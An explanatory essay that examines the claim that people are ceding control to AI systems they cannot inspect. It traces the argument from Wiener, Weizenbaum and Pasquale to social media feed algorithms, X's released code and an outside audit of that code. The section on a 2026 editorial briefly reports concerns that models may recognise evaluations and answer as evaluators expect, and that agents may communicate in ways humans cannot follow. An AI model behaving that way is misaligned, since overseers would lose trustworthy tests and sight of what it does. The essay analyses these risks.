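# Whether humanity is ceding control to AI systems it cannot inspect

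## What does the claim say, and where does it come from?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that do work that once required human judgement, such as choosing the posts in a social media feed, scoring loan applicants, reading X-rays or writing software. Engineers build most of today's systems by training a very large mathematical function, which means adjusting it automatically until it gives the right outputs for a set of examples, rather than by writing the rules themselves. The resulting system often works well, but the engineers often cannot explain in detail why it produced a particular output. Critics have concluded that people are handing control of their affairs to machines they cannot understand. Some reached this conclusion decades before today's systems existed.

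They rarely set it out step by step. Set out that way, it has five premises:

1. Consequential decisions pass through AI systems.
2. Nobody, the designers included, can inspect how those systems reach their outputs.
3. People cannot control what they cannot inspect.
4. So control is passing to the systems.
5. It will be hard to take back.

Premise 4 is really a conclusion from the first three, and it doesn't quite follow from them. If nobody can control a consequential system, people have lost something, but that alone doesn't show that the system has gained it. The company that owns the system may have gained it, or no one may have. Premise 5 is independent of the rest, since something can be hard to take back even if people understand it. Everyone understands a country's railway gauge, for example, but changing it is enormously expensive.

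Ceding control means losing certain practical abilities by handing over decisions, whether or not anyone intends it. The argument does not depend on machines wanting anything.

### How training produces opacity

An essay on black boxes in the magazine Eurozine describes a Twitter bot that its writer built in 2008. The bot followed its followers back but skipped spammers. To identify them, the code checked things such as whether more than 17 of an account's last 20 tweets contained a link, whether none of those 20 replied to anyone, and whether the account's description contained a word like "free" or "credit". Each yes added a point, each no subtracted one, and the bot treated any account with three or more points as a spammer. Anyone who reads the code can say why the bot skipped a given account.

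Machine learning can start from the same questions, but it leaves the points open. A procedure tries out values, compares the verdicts with accounts that people have already sorted into spam and not spam, and adjusts the values when the verdicts come out wrong. Neural networks take this a good deal further. The basic unit of a network multiplies each of its inputs by a number, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function *f*:

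*y* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

The *x*'s are the inputs. The *w*'s and *b* are the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A network has many such units arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer serve as the inputs of the next. Training usually starts from random weights. The procedure feeds in some examples, measures the error *L* between the network's outputs and the right answers, works out for every weight how *L* would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

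*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* sets the size of the step. The procedure then repeats with the next batch of examples, often hundreds of thousands of times. For a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the examples are at first stretches of text, and the right answer is the next word or word fragment. Later rounds of training use other targets but still adjust the weights in small steps like this one. People choose the objective (the quantity that training pushes up or down), the examples and the layout of the network, but they don't choose the individual weights.

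The owner of a trained network can print out every one of its weights, but the printout explains very little. Part of the problem is length. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights, and reading one per second would take about 5,500 years. The numbers are also hard to interpret. Every number in the Twitter bot belongs to a question in plain English, but in a network only the inputs to the first layer and the outputs of the last can be described that way. The values in between are sums of sums, and no one decided what the 4,000th unit of the tenth layer should stand for, if it stands for anything. Each weight also contributes to many outputs, and its effect on each depends on the other weights, so it usually has no specific purpose.

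Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, illustrated this in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. A person explaining how to spot a 7 would probably mention a horizontal bar and a slanting line. The network's inner units did not divide up the job that way, or in any other way a person would find natural.

The name "black box" is slightly misleading, because the owner can see every multiplication and redo it with the same result. But the owner has no description that is both short enough for a person to hold in mind and accurate enough to predict the next output, though interpretability researchers, who try to explain a model's behaviour by its internal computation, have recovered parts of one. This kind of opacity does not require a large neural network. The winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a public contest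 to improve film recommendations, combined more than 800 models. Chris Volinsky, who worked on it, told the Eurozine writer that there was "no way to comprehend that fully."

### Three sources of opacity

Burrell's paper is best known for distinguishing three reasons people cannot follow how a system turns input into output. A company or government agency may keep the system secret to protect it from competitors, people who would game it, or scrutiny. People may lack the technical training to read code and statistics. Or the system may be so large and complex that even trained people with full access cannot follow it.

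Someone turned down for a loan by a bank's model may face all three kinds of opacity at once. A court or regulator can order the bank to disclose the model, and the applicant can hire an expert, but neither step addresses the opacity that comes from scale and complexity. Premise 2 covers the designers, who have both access and training, so only this last kind of opacity can support it. Many of the stories people tell in favour of the claim, however, are about trade secrets.

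Opacity also depends on what a person needs to know. Rosenberg (1980), in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued that incomprehensibility is not a property of a computer system in the way that colour is a property of an orange. Her example was an airline reservation system that is clear to the clerks who use it every day but far too complex for the analysts who have to modify it. So a statement that a system is opaque is incomplete unless it specifies to whom and for what purpose.

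### What people can inspect and what they can control

The word "inspect" is just as broad. Inspecting an AI system can mean examining any of six things, and a person learns something very different from each. The table uses a lender's scoring model as the example.

| Level | What the inspector examines | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objective | The quantity that training pushes up or down, such as correct predictions of repayment within two years | Whether that quantity matches what the lender, or anyone else, really wants |
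| Inputs | The data about each applicant, and the past cases used in training | How the model combines them |
| Code | The program that runs the training and computes the scores | Almost everything about a particular score, since what training produced sits in the weights |
| Weights | The trained numbers | What they stand for |
| Internal computation | The intermediate values that the network produces for one applicant | Which of these values matter, and what they represent |
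| Behaviour | The scores for chosen applications, for instance the same form with a different postcode | Cases that nobody has tried |

An engineer at the lender with the right permissions can look at all six, but cannot reliably translate the internal computation into reasons. Premise 2 is therefore false if read literally, since designers inspect a great deal. It is plausible as a claim about understanding the internal computation of large networks, but a critic who reads it that way needs a stronger argument for premise 3, one showing that the other levels of inspection are not enough for control.

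Control also has four parts: the practical ability to set a system's goal, foresee its effects, correct it and withdraw it. People can have some of these abilities without the others. A manager can withdraw the scoring model without understanding it, provided that the lender still employs people who know how to assess a loan. Engineers can correct the model without reading its weights by adding examples of its mistakes to the training data and retraining it, although they then have to test whether the change has made something else worse. Setting the goal means writing an objective, which is usually short and legible but hard to match to what people want. Opacity limits foresight most, because without an account of how the model works, engineers have only its past behaviour to go on when a new kind of applicant turns up. Premise 3 is strongest for foresight and weakest for withdrawal.

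The four abilities may also belong to different people. The lender's managers can have all four while the applicant has none, and the word "humanity" doesn't accurately describe either party.

People who can check a machine's output may still accept it without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested for it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They gave students a simulated flight task in which some had only instruments to watch, while others also had an automated aid that was usually but not always right. The instruments gave the students everything they needed to catch the aid's mistakes. When the aid failed to announce a real event, the students who had it often missed the event, which psychologists call an error of omission. Students with only the instruments did better. When the aid recommended the wrong action,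 many students followed the recommendation even though the instruments contradicted it, which is called an error of commission.

Opacity probably makes the tendency worse. Rosenberg argued that users of a large incomprehensible system must either redo the work they wanted the computer to do or accept its output uncritically. This is a little overstated, since a bank can rework a sample of its decisions by hand and learn a fair amount about the rest. But a clerk handling a single case does face that choice in practice, so a human signature on every decision is weak evidence that a human controls the decisions.

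### Where the argument comes from

The classic early statement of the argument is by Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the assumption that nothing can come out of a machine except what its makers have put in.

Wiener's evidence was a checkers program developed at IBM. The simplest game-playing machines of the time scored each possible move by adding up factors such as the pieces gained and their mobility, each with a fixed weight. A learning machine stopped playing from time to time, reviewed the record of past games and reset the weights to the values that best matched the games won. After 10 to 20 hours of this, the checkers program could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that such machines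 escape from the "completely effective control" of their makers. Training still works in broadly this way, but it adjusts billions of weights instead of a handful, and programmers no longer supply the list of factors.

He worried that people may come to understand what a machine is doing only long after it has finished, though he did not think any machine was incomprehensible in principle. By then their criticism is useless, as it is for a driver whose car has hit the wall before he can react. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which the muscles work but the patient gets no signals about where his limbs are, and so cannot stand up. Someone who has a working off switch but no information about when to press it is in much the same state. This is still about the best short argument for premise 3, because it explains how people who lack knowledge can lose control even when they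 still have the power to intervene.

Wiener was equally worried about goals. If a machine is too fast to stop, he wrote, its users had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it." One of his examples was a learning machine trained on war games to direct a nuclear war, which might win on points at the cost of national survival. Another was a bottle factory, programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory is a weaker example than it looks, because failures of that kind can be prevented by checking a machine's behaviour in time, in this case by counting the bottles, without understanding its internals. On premise 4, he thought that the writer Samuel Butler's old prediction that machines would come to dominate mankind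 was drawing nearer. But he based this on an analogy with clever slaves who come to dominate their masters, and the checkers program gave him no evidence for it.

Twelve years later Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist and colleague of Wiener's at MIT, declared that Wiener's possibility had become fact. Weizenbaum had written ELIZA, an early chatbot, and had come to distrust the enthusiasm around his own field. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, Weizenbaum (1972) quoted Wiener at length but blamed the size and history of computer systems rather than their speed.

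Weizenbaum thought well of two programs, Dendral in chemistry and Mathlab in mathematics. Both rested on explicit theories, so a user who disputed a result (programming errors aside) was disputing a theory and could argue about it. Governments and armies, however, relied on programs that teams of programmers had strung together over many years from whatever techniques worked. By the time such a system came into use, most of those programmers had left, and no person or small group could understand it. Weizenbaum concluded that officials were deciding by rules that "no one knows explicitly", and that the rules were becoming "immune to change", because anyone who altered a system without understanding it would probably break it.

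He repeated the argument in a chapter on incomprehensible programs in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In a passage that Eurozine reprints, he added that a substantial modification might leave a system "possibly unrestorable", and that such systems "can therefore only grow." He thus connects premises 2 and 5: people cannot remove the system because they no longer know what depends on it.

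Weizenbaum's evidence for the military cases was thin. He mentioned the target selection systems used in Vietnam and the Pentagon's war games, but he identified no particular system and documented no particular decision. His civilian example was the operating systems of certain large computers, which were unpopular but impossible to get rid of. He was about half right about those. Descendants of the mainframe operating system that IBM sold in the 1960s still run in banks, which fits his point that people come to depend on such systems and find them hard to withdraw. But IBM has changed them profoundly, so his claim that they are immune to change has held up less well.

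He also would not have accepted premise 4 as stated. In his account, policy makers had abdicated, and responsibility had "altogether evaporated" rather than passing to machines. The Pentagon's systems had, in effect, no authors, so there was nobody to disagree with. He was scathing about anyone who called this inevitable, because he held that individual computer scientists could decide what to build and what to refuse.

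Every program that Weizenbaum had in mind was ordinary code, written by people. The Eurozine essay builds a reply on this. It argues that if software has been incomprehensible since the 1960s, machine learning did not end an era of transparent machines. The essay cites the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who answered the saying that a computer only does what its programmer told it to do. He wrote in 1967 that with large programs, "There isn't any one programmer." Engineers cope with the problem by testing systems from the outside and, in aircraft, by installing several programs written by separate teams and comparing the results. The essay grants that fifty years without a catastrophe do not prove the practice harmless. The reply also overlooks a difference between the old opacity and the new. A patient reader of human code can often recover what the author of each line meant by it, but no one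 meant anything by the weights of a machine-learning model.

Writers often cite Frank Pasquale's *The Black Box Society* (2015) alongside Weizenbaum, though its complaint is nearly the opposite. Pasquale, an American law professor, writes about the companies that score people's reputations, run search engines and trade in financial markets. These firms know far more about the public than the public knows about them. He argues that they maintain this imbalance through real secrecy (locks and passwords), legal secrecy (trade secret law and confidentiality agreements), and obfuscation, which includes burying the facts in needless complexity. He defines opacity as "remediable incomprehensibility", and his argument depends mostly on the idea that it can be fixed.

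A court order for full disclosure would largely solve the problem in most of Pasquale's cases. Someone inside the firm knows which factors go into the score and why, and the remaining task is to get that knowledge to regulators and the public. The same order would achieve almost nothing in Weizenbaum's cases, because no one inside knows either. The two complaints overlap when a firm deliberately makes its products complicated and eventually loses track of them itself. But Pasquale's book mainly supports premise 1, that consequential decisions pass through automated systems. It supports premise 2 only for outsiders, and it points to a different premise 4, in which control is passing to companies.

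The most prominent recent version of the claim comes from inside the industry. In June 2026, Eric Horvitz, the chief scientific officer of Microsoft, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, published an editorial in *Science* about a narrowing window in which people can still understand AI. They wrote that without sustained efforts, people may come to depend on "systems that we can neither adequately understand nor effectively guide" (quoted in Pettersen (2026), *When the Creation Becomes Opaque*). Horvitz had already remarked in *A Moment in Time for AI* (2024) that the capabilities of neural networks were emerging faster than anyone's understanding of the principles beneath them.

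They pointed to three trends, which TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* sets out:

- AI systems increasingly design and refine other AI systems, in cycles that can run ahead of human understanding. People still see the results, but the mechanisms behind them get harder to explain. Horvitz and West call this operational opacity.
- AI agents, which are language models that take actions through software tools over many steps, increasingly communicate with one another. Their exchanges may drift away from human language and reasoning while remaining coherent among the agents. This is interactional opacity.
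- Systems that stay with a person for a long time build up a detailed model of that person, including fears and the need to belong. The machine's picture of people improves while people's picture of the machine gets worse.

The trend towards AI that designs AI extends Weizenbaum's concern about programs whose programmers have left, since these systems may have had no human programmer at all. The worry about systems that know their users is closer to Pasquale's concern about one-sided knowledge, with the AI system in place of the company. Horvitz and West also warned that models may come to recognise when they are being evaluated and give the responses that evaluators expect. This matters to the argument because engineers who cannot read a model's internals rely on inspecting its behaviour instead. Horvitz and West proposed that systems that help to build other systems should produce explanations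 people can examine, that agents should communicate in ways people can follow, and that tests should look more like real use.

This position is more moderate than premise 2 as critics usually put it. Horvitz and West hold that understanding is now partial rather than impossible, that even partial understanding can catch risks before they become too deeply embedded to undo, and that it will shrink if nobody works to keep it. So they offer premises 2 and 5 as conditional forecasts. They mostly take premise 3 for granted, at least in the sentence about understanding and guiding, where they mention the two failures together without arguing that one causes the other.

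They also raise a possibility they call more subtle, that "we will gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI." People would then stop examining systems they could still inspect. This would be automation bias on the scale of a society, and it resembles gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in their own institutions.

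## How does a social media feed choose posts, and do its engineers understand it?

Feeds are a good first test of premise 2, the claim that nobody, not even the designers, can inspect how AI systems reach their outputs. People spend hours a day on feeds, and many assume they are black boxes. A feed is the output of a recommender system, software that picks and orders the items a user sees. Most feeds order posts by predicted engagement, meaning recorded user actions such as likes, replies, shares and viewing time. Engineers have published a lot about how they do this, and X, formerly Twitter, has released a large part of its code.

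### From millions of posts to one feed

A user who opens an app wants to see posts within a second or so, and the platform may have millions to choose from. It can't run a large neural network on every one of them in that time. Zou and Sun (2025), in *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems*, give this as the reason platforms choose posts in stages. Faster methods first narrow the selection, and the large network runs only on the posts that remain.

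X's For You feed mixes posts from accounts the user follows with posts from strangers. It works in five main steps, which X (2026) describes in the README (introductory file) of its public code.

1. **Gather candidates.** Some posts come from accounts the user follows. To find others, one network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, and another turns each post into a list of the same length. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and keeps the posts with the highest totals.
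2. **Filter.** Fixed rules remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked or muted accounts and posts containing words the user has muted.
3. **Predict.** A larger network estimates, for each remaining post, the probability that this user will take each of 15 actions. They include liking, replying, reposting, lingering on the post, blocking its author and reporting it.
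4. **Combine.** The system turns the 15 probabilities into one score.
5. **Order.** It lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, adjusts the scores of posts from strangers, sorts the posts and keeps the top ones. A last filter takes out deleted posts, spam and gore.

The combining step is a weighted sum over the actions:

score = Σ (scoring weight × predicted probability of the action)

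People set the scoring weights, unlike the weights inside a neural network, which training adjusts. There is only about one scoring weight for each action. Actions the platform wants, such as likes, have positive scoring weights, while blocks and reports have negative ones.

In an invented example with three actions, the platform sets the scoring weights at 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and −50 for a report. The network supplies the probabilities in the first three columns.

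| | Like | Reply | Report | Score | Score if the reply weight is 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.34 | −0.11 |

Post A scores 1 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.01 − 50 × 0.001 = 0.15, and post B scores 1 × 0.04 + 10 × 0.05 − 50 × 0.004 = 0.34. B goes first, even though this user is more likely to like A and less likely to report it. If someone at the platform cuts the reply weight from 10 to 1 without changing the network, the same two posts score 0.06 and −0.11 for the same user, so A goes first. The posts tie at a reply weight of 5.25.

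Real scoring weights can be more uneven than these. In the weights Twitter published in 2023, one reply counted as much as 27 likes, or 150 likes if the post's author then engaged with it. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), two University of St. Gallen researchers who audited the company's code, report these figures.

The network learns to predict these probabilities from every post the platform has shown to someone, with what that person did as the right answer. Anyone who knows the scoring weights and the probabilities can say exactly why B came first. The engineers can also see the network's weights and intermediate values, but they can't translate those into reasons for giving B a reply probability of 0.05. For a feed like this one, premise 2 depends on the probabilities and, less visibly, on the similarity scores used to gather candidates.

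### The case that feeds are simple

Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks people exaggerate how mysterious social media algorithms are. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he argues that they are "simple to understand" and that corporate secrecy is a separate problem. He compares them with cars and smartphones, which people understand well enough even though many of their details are proprietary.

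According to Narayanan, most engagement predictions are based on how similar users engaged with similar posts. Two users count as similar mainly because they have engaged with the same things in the past. Who they follow also matters, as do traits like language and location, especially for new users. He estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves records on more than half a million videos.

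He pieced this together from research papers, company documentation and the internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked in 2021. Companies discuss their methods quite openly at engineering conferences, so he doubts that competition is a good reason for secrecy. But they rarely publish the information that matters to users and society, above all the effects of their algorithms. This is close to Frank Pasquale's complaint about one-sided knowledge, which disclosure would largely address.

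Facebook's history partly supports Narayanan. In 2010 the company ordered its feed with a formula called EdgeRank. It multiplied a score for how close the user was to the poster by a number for the type of item, and reduced the result as the item aged. Engineers wrote the rule for closeness by hand and guessed which types of item people would prefer, such as photos over text. Machine learning later replaced most of this. By 2018 the formula was roughly the one shown above, with an added adjustment for closeness. Trained models supplied the probabilities, and people set the scoring weights. Facebook at first counted a reshare 30 times as much as a like, then cut that to 1.5 times in 2020. The formula stayed short and readable, but people set fewer of its numbers than before.

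The essay gives the example of matrix factorisation, which Netflix Prize contestants used with great success. The method takes a huge table of who rated what and works out a set of hidden attributes for the films and matching tastes for the viewers. In a toy version, the attributes might turn out to be "funny" and "informative", but the method only numbers them. An engineer who sees that a film has a value of 0.8 for attribute 37 has to look at the films that score highly on that attribute and guess what it means. So someone can understand matrix factorisation completely and still be unable to say, in ordinary words, why it recommends a particular film.

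Inspecting a recommendation system's inputs isn't enough to understand it. Some Netflix users complained that the company seemed to choose film thumbnails by the viewer's race, for example by showing Black users an image of two minor Black characters. Netflix replied that it doesn't ask for users' race. Narayanan points out that both sides could be right, because a model trained on viewing histories can learn something very like a category for race without anyone programming it in.

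Narayanan thinks that the algorithms use a simple mechanism but have complex effects. In his view, engineers have very little control over those effects because they depend on how millions of users and creators respond.

In an online discussion, a former engineer who worked on music recommendations at a large technology company gave a similar account. The engineers fed many carefully built signals into a small neural network that predicted several kinds of engagement, then put its outputs into a formula that data scientists had devised. The engineer gathered that the company's main video recommender worked in a comparable way. The music team A/B-tested every change, giving the new version to a random group of users and comparing their behaviour with that of users who had the old one. An improvement of half a percent on a secondary measure counted as a major win. The team aimed to keep people's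 accounts active rather than to maximise total engagement, and it deliberately avoided promoting certain categories of content. The engineer concluded that such systems may be black boxes to users but not to their builders, who find only the social side effects hard to predict.

This is one anonymous recollection, mostly about music, from an engineer who had left the company a couple of years earlier and described its systems only as they were then. But it is plausible and fits what companies have published about that generation of recommenders. Its weak spot is the A/B test, which shows that a change worked but not why. The engineers were good at inspecting their system's behaviour, but a team can run thousands of such tests, and know a great deal about what its system does, with only a rough idea of what happens between input and output.

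Chris Meserole, then a researcher at the Brookings Institution, lists almost the same steps as Narayanan in Brookings' *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms?* but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He notes that the model behind Facebook's feed had 12 trillion weights, about 70 times as many as GPT-3, and concludes that nobody can reliably tell why it made a particular recommendation. Companies also retrain such models often, so an explanation may be out of date within a month. He advises policymakers who want access to code and weights to ask for the system's outputs instead.

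The 12 trillion figure makes the problem look a bit worse than it is. Such models typically keep most of their weights in lookup tables, with a short row of numbers for each user, page or post, and a single prediction uses only a tiny fraction of the rows. But the part of the network that combines those rows is opaque, like any large network.

Narayanan and Meserole disagree less than it seems, because they have different purposes in mind. Rosenberg's airline reservation example showed that people can understand a system well enough for one purpose but not for another. A legislator asking why a feed is full of quarrels needs to know the objective and the scoring weights, and Narayanan is right that these are easy to follow once someone discloses them. A user asking why a certain post appeared this morning needs an account of the internal computation, and Meserole is right that nobody has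 a reliable one. Narayanan's own example of unlabelled attributes supports Meserole's point. The legislator's question matters more here, since the worry about lost control is about what feeds do in general, but premise 2 as critics state it covers both questions.

### What transformers change

The older systems used named inputs, called features, such as the number of times a user had liked an author's posts in the past month. Someone had chosen each feature and knew what it meant, and the team could remove it to see the effect.

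Large platforms are moving from hand-built features to transformers, the network design behind chatbots. A transformer takes a sequence of items and computes, for each one, how much to draw on the others. *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference* (2024) describes HSTU, a variant for recommendations. It treats the user's past actions as a sequence, much as a language model treats text. It finds candidates by predicting the next item, then ranks them by predicting what the user will do with each one. A uniform stack of layers replaces the separately designed modules of older recommenders.

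Companies are moving away from hand-designed features mostly for commercial reasons. *TGR* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Tencent, explains that older models stopped improving as engineers made them larger, partly because the models could combine features only in ways that someone had thought of. HSTU scaled to trillions of weights and brought a 12.4% gain in an online A/B test at Meta. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) describes an advertising model that learns from data how features interact. Together with other improvements, it raised conversions, such as purchases after an ad, by 6% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook. *Scaling Recommender Transformers to One Billion Parameters* (Khrylchenko, Matveev and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem of scale. With gains like these available, a company that kept hand-designed features to make its model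 easier to understand would probably lose revenue.

X made the change in the version it released in 2026. That version uses a transformer adapted from Grok-1, a language model by its sister company xAI, and X says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics from the system." The transformer works from the user's history of likes, replies and shares. The change removes much of what made the former music engineer's system clear to its builders.

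But X has kept the rest of the pipeline, including its filters, its rule against repeated authors and its weighted sum of predicted actions. It also designed the transformer so that candidate posts cannot influence one another's scores. An engineer can therefore change one post, or one item in a user's history, and measure how the score changes. This makes the model's behaviour easier to inspect, although inspecting its inputs has become less informative.

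Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, has gone further with a family of models called OneRec. *TGR* describes a single model, with between 0.1 billion and 8 billion weights, that generates recommendations directly instead of gathering candidates and then ranking them. Tencent has built a related model that generates a whole list at once. Its engineers put the trade-off between accuracy, user interest and diversity into the training objective. Systems like these may have no separate set of probabilities for people to weigh, so the division in the worked example starts to break down. People still choose the goal, but shifting the balance may mean retraining the model instead of editing one number. Tencent still uses its existing filters for safety, duplicates and business rules.

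Some engineers who build recommenders say the systems are hard to follow. In *PushDualGen*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) at Kuaishou write that generative recommenders are black boxes, which makes their logic difficult to trace and hinders their deployment. Their paper is about push notifications, where a bad choice annoys people who hadn't opened the app. They make this claim while introducing a remedy, so readers should expect some emphasis on the problem. Still, it is direct evidence that at least this newer kind of recommender is not transparent to its builders.

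An earlier Kuaishou model wrote out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before choosing a video. Lin and colleagues found this too slow for notifications. Their model picks the video first, as a string of eight code numbers, and can then write a short text as an explanation. In a 14-day A/B test of about 150 million users, the share of recommended videos that people effectively played rose from 64.46% to 69.94%, and the dislike rate fell from 0.053% to 0.033%.

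Those are good results for a recommender, but they are little evidence that the explanations are true. The model writes the text after it has chosen the video, so the text cannot have caused the choice. The engineers also trained the model to reproduce notification copy, which is written to get people to tap, not to report why a video was chosen. They give some examples in which the text fits the user's history, but they did not test whether changing the history item it mentions would change the recommendation, which is roughly the test needed to show that the explanation is true.

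### What X released in 2026

Elon Musk, X's owner, promised on 10 January 2026 to publish all the code that decides which posts and advertisements users see, and to repeat this every four weeks. X released the code on 20 January. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on online advertising, found that the release included the architecture but not the values of the scoring weights, the trained model, the training data or anything on how X ranks advertisements. X described the part containing the transformer as example code and said it was representative of the internal model except for some optimisations for scale.

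So in January a reader could see the formula from the worked example, and learn that a reply counts in a post's favor and a report counts against it, but not how much each one counts.

A release on 15 May filled part of the gap. According to X, it includes a small trained model, a program that runs the gathering and ranking steps from start to finish, a service that classifies posts (as spam, for instance), and code for placing advertisements. The model has two transformer layers, represents each item by 256 numbers, and comes in an archive of about 3 gigabytes. Two layers of that width hold only a few million weights, so most of the archive is presumably lookup tables.

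Outsiders can now run experiments on the model X has released, as well as read what X has published. They can give the model an invented user history, change one like and see how its predictions change. But X calls it a mini version, and results from it may not apply to the model that orders the real feed. X has published little about how the two differ, which makes it hard to tell which results would apply.

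### An audit of the code

The most thorough outside reading of X's code, by Bekavac and Mayer, covers the September 2025 version. They used that version because X's own help pages still referred to it and they had begun before the rewritten code appeared. Their findings therefore don't apply directly to the releases of January and May 2026.

The 2025 release has about 615,000 lines of code, too many to read in order, so Bekavac and Mayer worked backwards. They used X's public statements to list the components worth checking, then started from the code that assembles the finished feed and traced each signal back to whatever produces it. They set aside code that the running feed never calls. Each trace ended either inside the release or at something X had not published. They used Anthropic's Claude models to help trace references through the code, then verified every claim themselves.

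They sorted the components into four classes:

| Class | What the release contains | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I. Fully inspectable | The logic and its values | The formula that puts an account's reputation on a scale from 0 to 100 |
| II. Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values X uses | The factor that lowers posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow |
| III. Interface only | A call to an outside service or model | The component that attaches Grok's labels to posts |
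| IV. Opaque | Only a name | The table of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into feeds |

They traced how one reply by a paying, verified author reaches a viewer who doesn't follow that author. The system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts. A fixed rule, which anyone can read in the code, drops any post older than 48 hours. A model called Navi, which X did not release, then predicts 15 kinds of engagement. The system multiplies these predictions by scoring weights. By default, it then multiplies the result by 0.75 because the post is from a stranger and by 0.75 again because it is a reply, which leaves 0.5625 of the original score. The release names 30 scoring weights, but all of them default to zero. With those defaults, no post would earn anything for engagement, so X evidently sets the real values elsewhere.

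Bekavac and Mayer counted 13 "transparency dead-ends", points where the running code depends on something that the release lacks. They fall into five groups:

| What is missing | Dead-ends |
| --- | --- |
| Trained models and the services that run them | The Navi ranking model; an alternative ranking model called Phoenix; the service that scores how well posts match a user's interests; the Grok model and prompts that label posts |
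| Definitions of labels | The full set of Grok's labels, including those for political leaning; the codes for Grok's topics |
| Data kept outside the release | Settings and data for the reputation score; the table of evergreen posts; the index of evergreen videos; the source of three kinds of verification badge |
| Settings | The real values of the 30 scoring weights; the switches that turn components on and off |
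| A whole product | The video system behind a carousel in the feed |

An outsider therefore can't tell which kinds of engagement X rewards most, how much a verification badge counts, or how Grok's labels affect what X removes. According to a comment in the code, X uses the label for political leaning only for measurement, and nothing in the release contradicts that. The code can also log how many left-leaning and right-leaning posts each viewer received, but an auditor can't see whether X has switched this on or where the records go.

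The audit's "reachability check", which set aside unused code, mattered a lot. X had left old code from 2023 in its release, with 36 references to parameters that no longer exist there. Less careful auditors would have reported these as further gaps, or accused X of practices it had abandoned.

To go further, an auditor would need the values of the settings used in production, the instructions and accuracy figures for Grok's labels, a list of the parts of the code that actually run, and releases that keep up with the live system. Bekavac and Mayer add that even with Grok's prompts and weights, an auditor could not reliably reproduce its labels, since a language model may label the same post differently on a second run. This seems slightly too pessimistic, because X could hand over the labels it stores, and anyone with the weights can turn off most of the randomness, although reproducing a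 label would not explain it.

Most of the 13 dead-ends exist because X keeps information secret. Someone at X can look up the scoring weights, the switches and the table of evergreen posts, so these gaps count against X's openness but don't support premise 2. European law lets some researchers request this kind of information. The trained models are different, because even if X published them, outsiders could run them but still not understand how they reach their predictions.

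Part of a feed's ranking can move from code that people can read into a model that they can't, as happened with Twitter's verification badge. In 2023, Twitter's code multiplied the scores of paying, verified authors by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for viewers who didn't. Anyone could read the rule and object to it. In the 2025 release, those boosts are gone or in code that no longer runs, and the badge is one of many inputs to the ranking model. Its effect might be large, small or even negative, and might differ between viewers. X's engineers can't read this effect from the model's weights, but they can measure it for any viewer they choose by scoring the same posts with the badge switched on and off. That test wouldn't show them how the model produces the effect.

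## Did platforms foresee what their feeds do to people, and can they change it?

Platforms have been much better at understanding their ranking rules than at predicting how people will respond to those rules. Engineers who can explain why one post outranked another still can't predict what will happen once millions of people see feeds ordered by the same rules, react to them, and start writing the kind of post that does well.

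### A readable rule with unpredictable effects

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan calls social media platforms complex systems, in which the behaviour of the whole is hard to predict from the parts. He compares them to road traffic, where adding a road can slow everyone down. He thinks Twitter's users and its algorithm shape each other, so people are wrong to argue over whether the algorithm rewards negativity or the users are simply negative. American politicians, for example, became less civil on Twitter because uncivil posts got more attention, which can happen even when the ranking rule isn't written to favour incivility.

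Small changes to a rule can also have very large effects. Narayanan simulated a post spreading through a network and then made people less likely to see it. A 10% reduction left its reach almost unchanged, while a 20% reduction cut its reach tenfold. The reason is easiest to see with some invented numbers. Suppose that each person who sees a post leads, by resharing it, to *R* more people seeing it on average. If *R* is above 1, the post can keep spreading until it runs out of people. If *R* is below 1, the chain dies out, and each initial viewer leads to an average total of

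1 / (1 − *R*)

viewers. With *R* at 1.15, a 10% cut gives 1.035, and the post still spreads. A 20% cut gives 0.92, and the total is only about 12 viewers for each initial one. Engineers who know their own rule perfectly would still need to know *R*, which depends on the users and differs from post to post.

Narayanan also cites a 2016 study whose researchers tried to predict how often people would retweet a tweet. They used only information available when it was posted, namely its content and facts about its author, such as follower count and past success. Their best model explained no more than half the variance in retweet counts, and a model that ignored the content did almost as well. Since an author's follower count barely changes from one tweet to the next, the models were nearly useless for predicting which of that author's tweets would spread widely.

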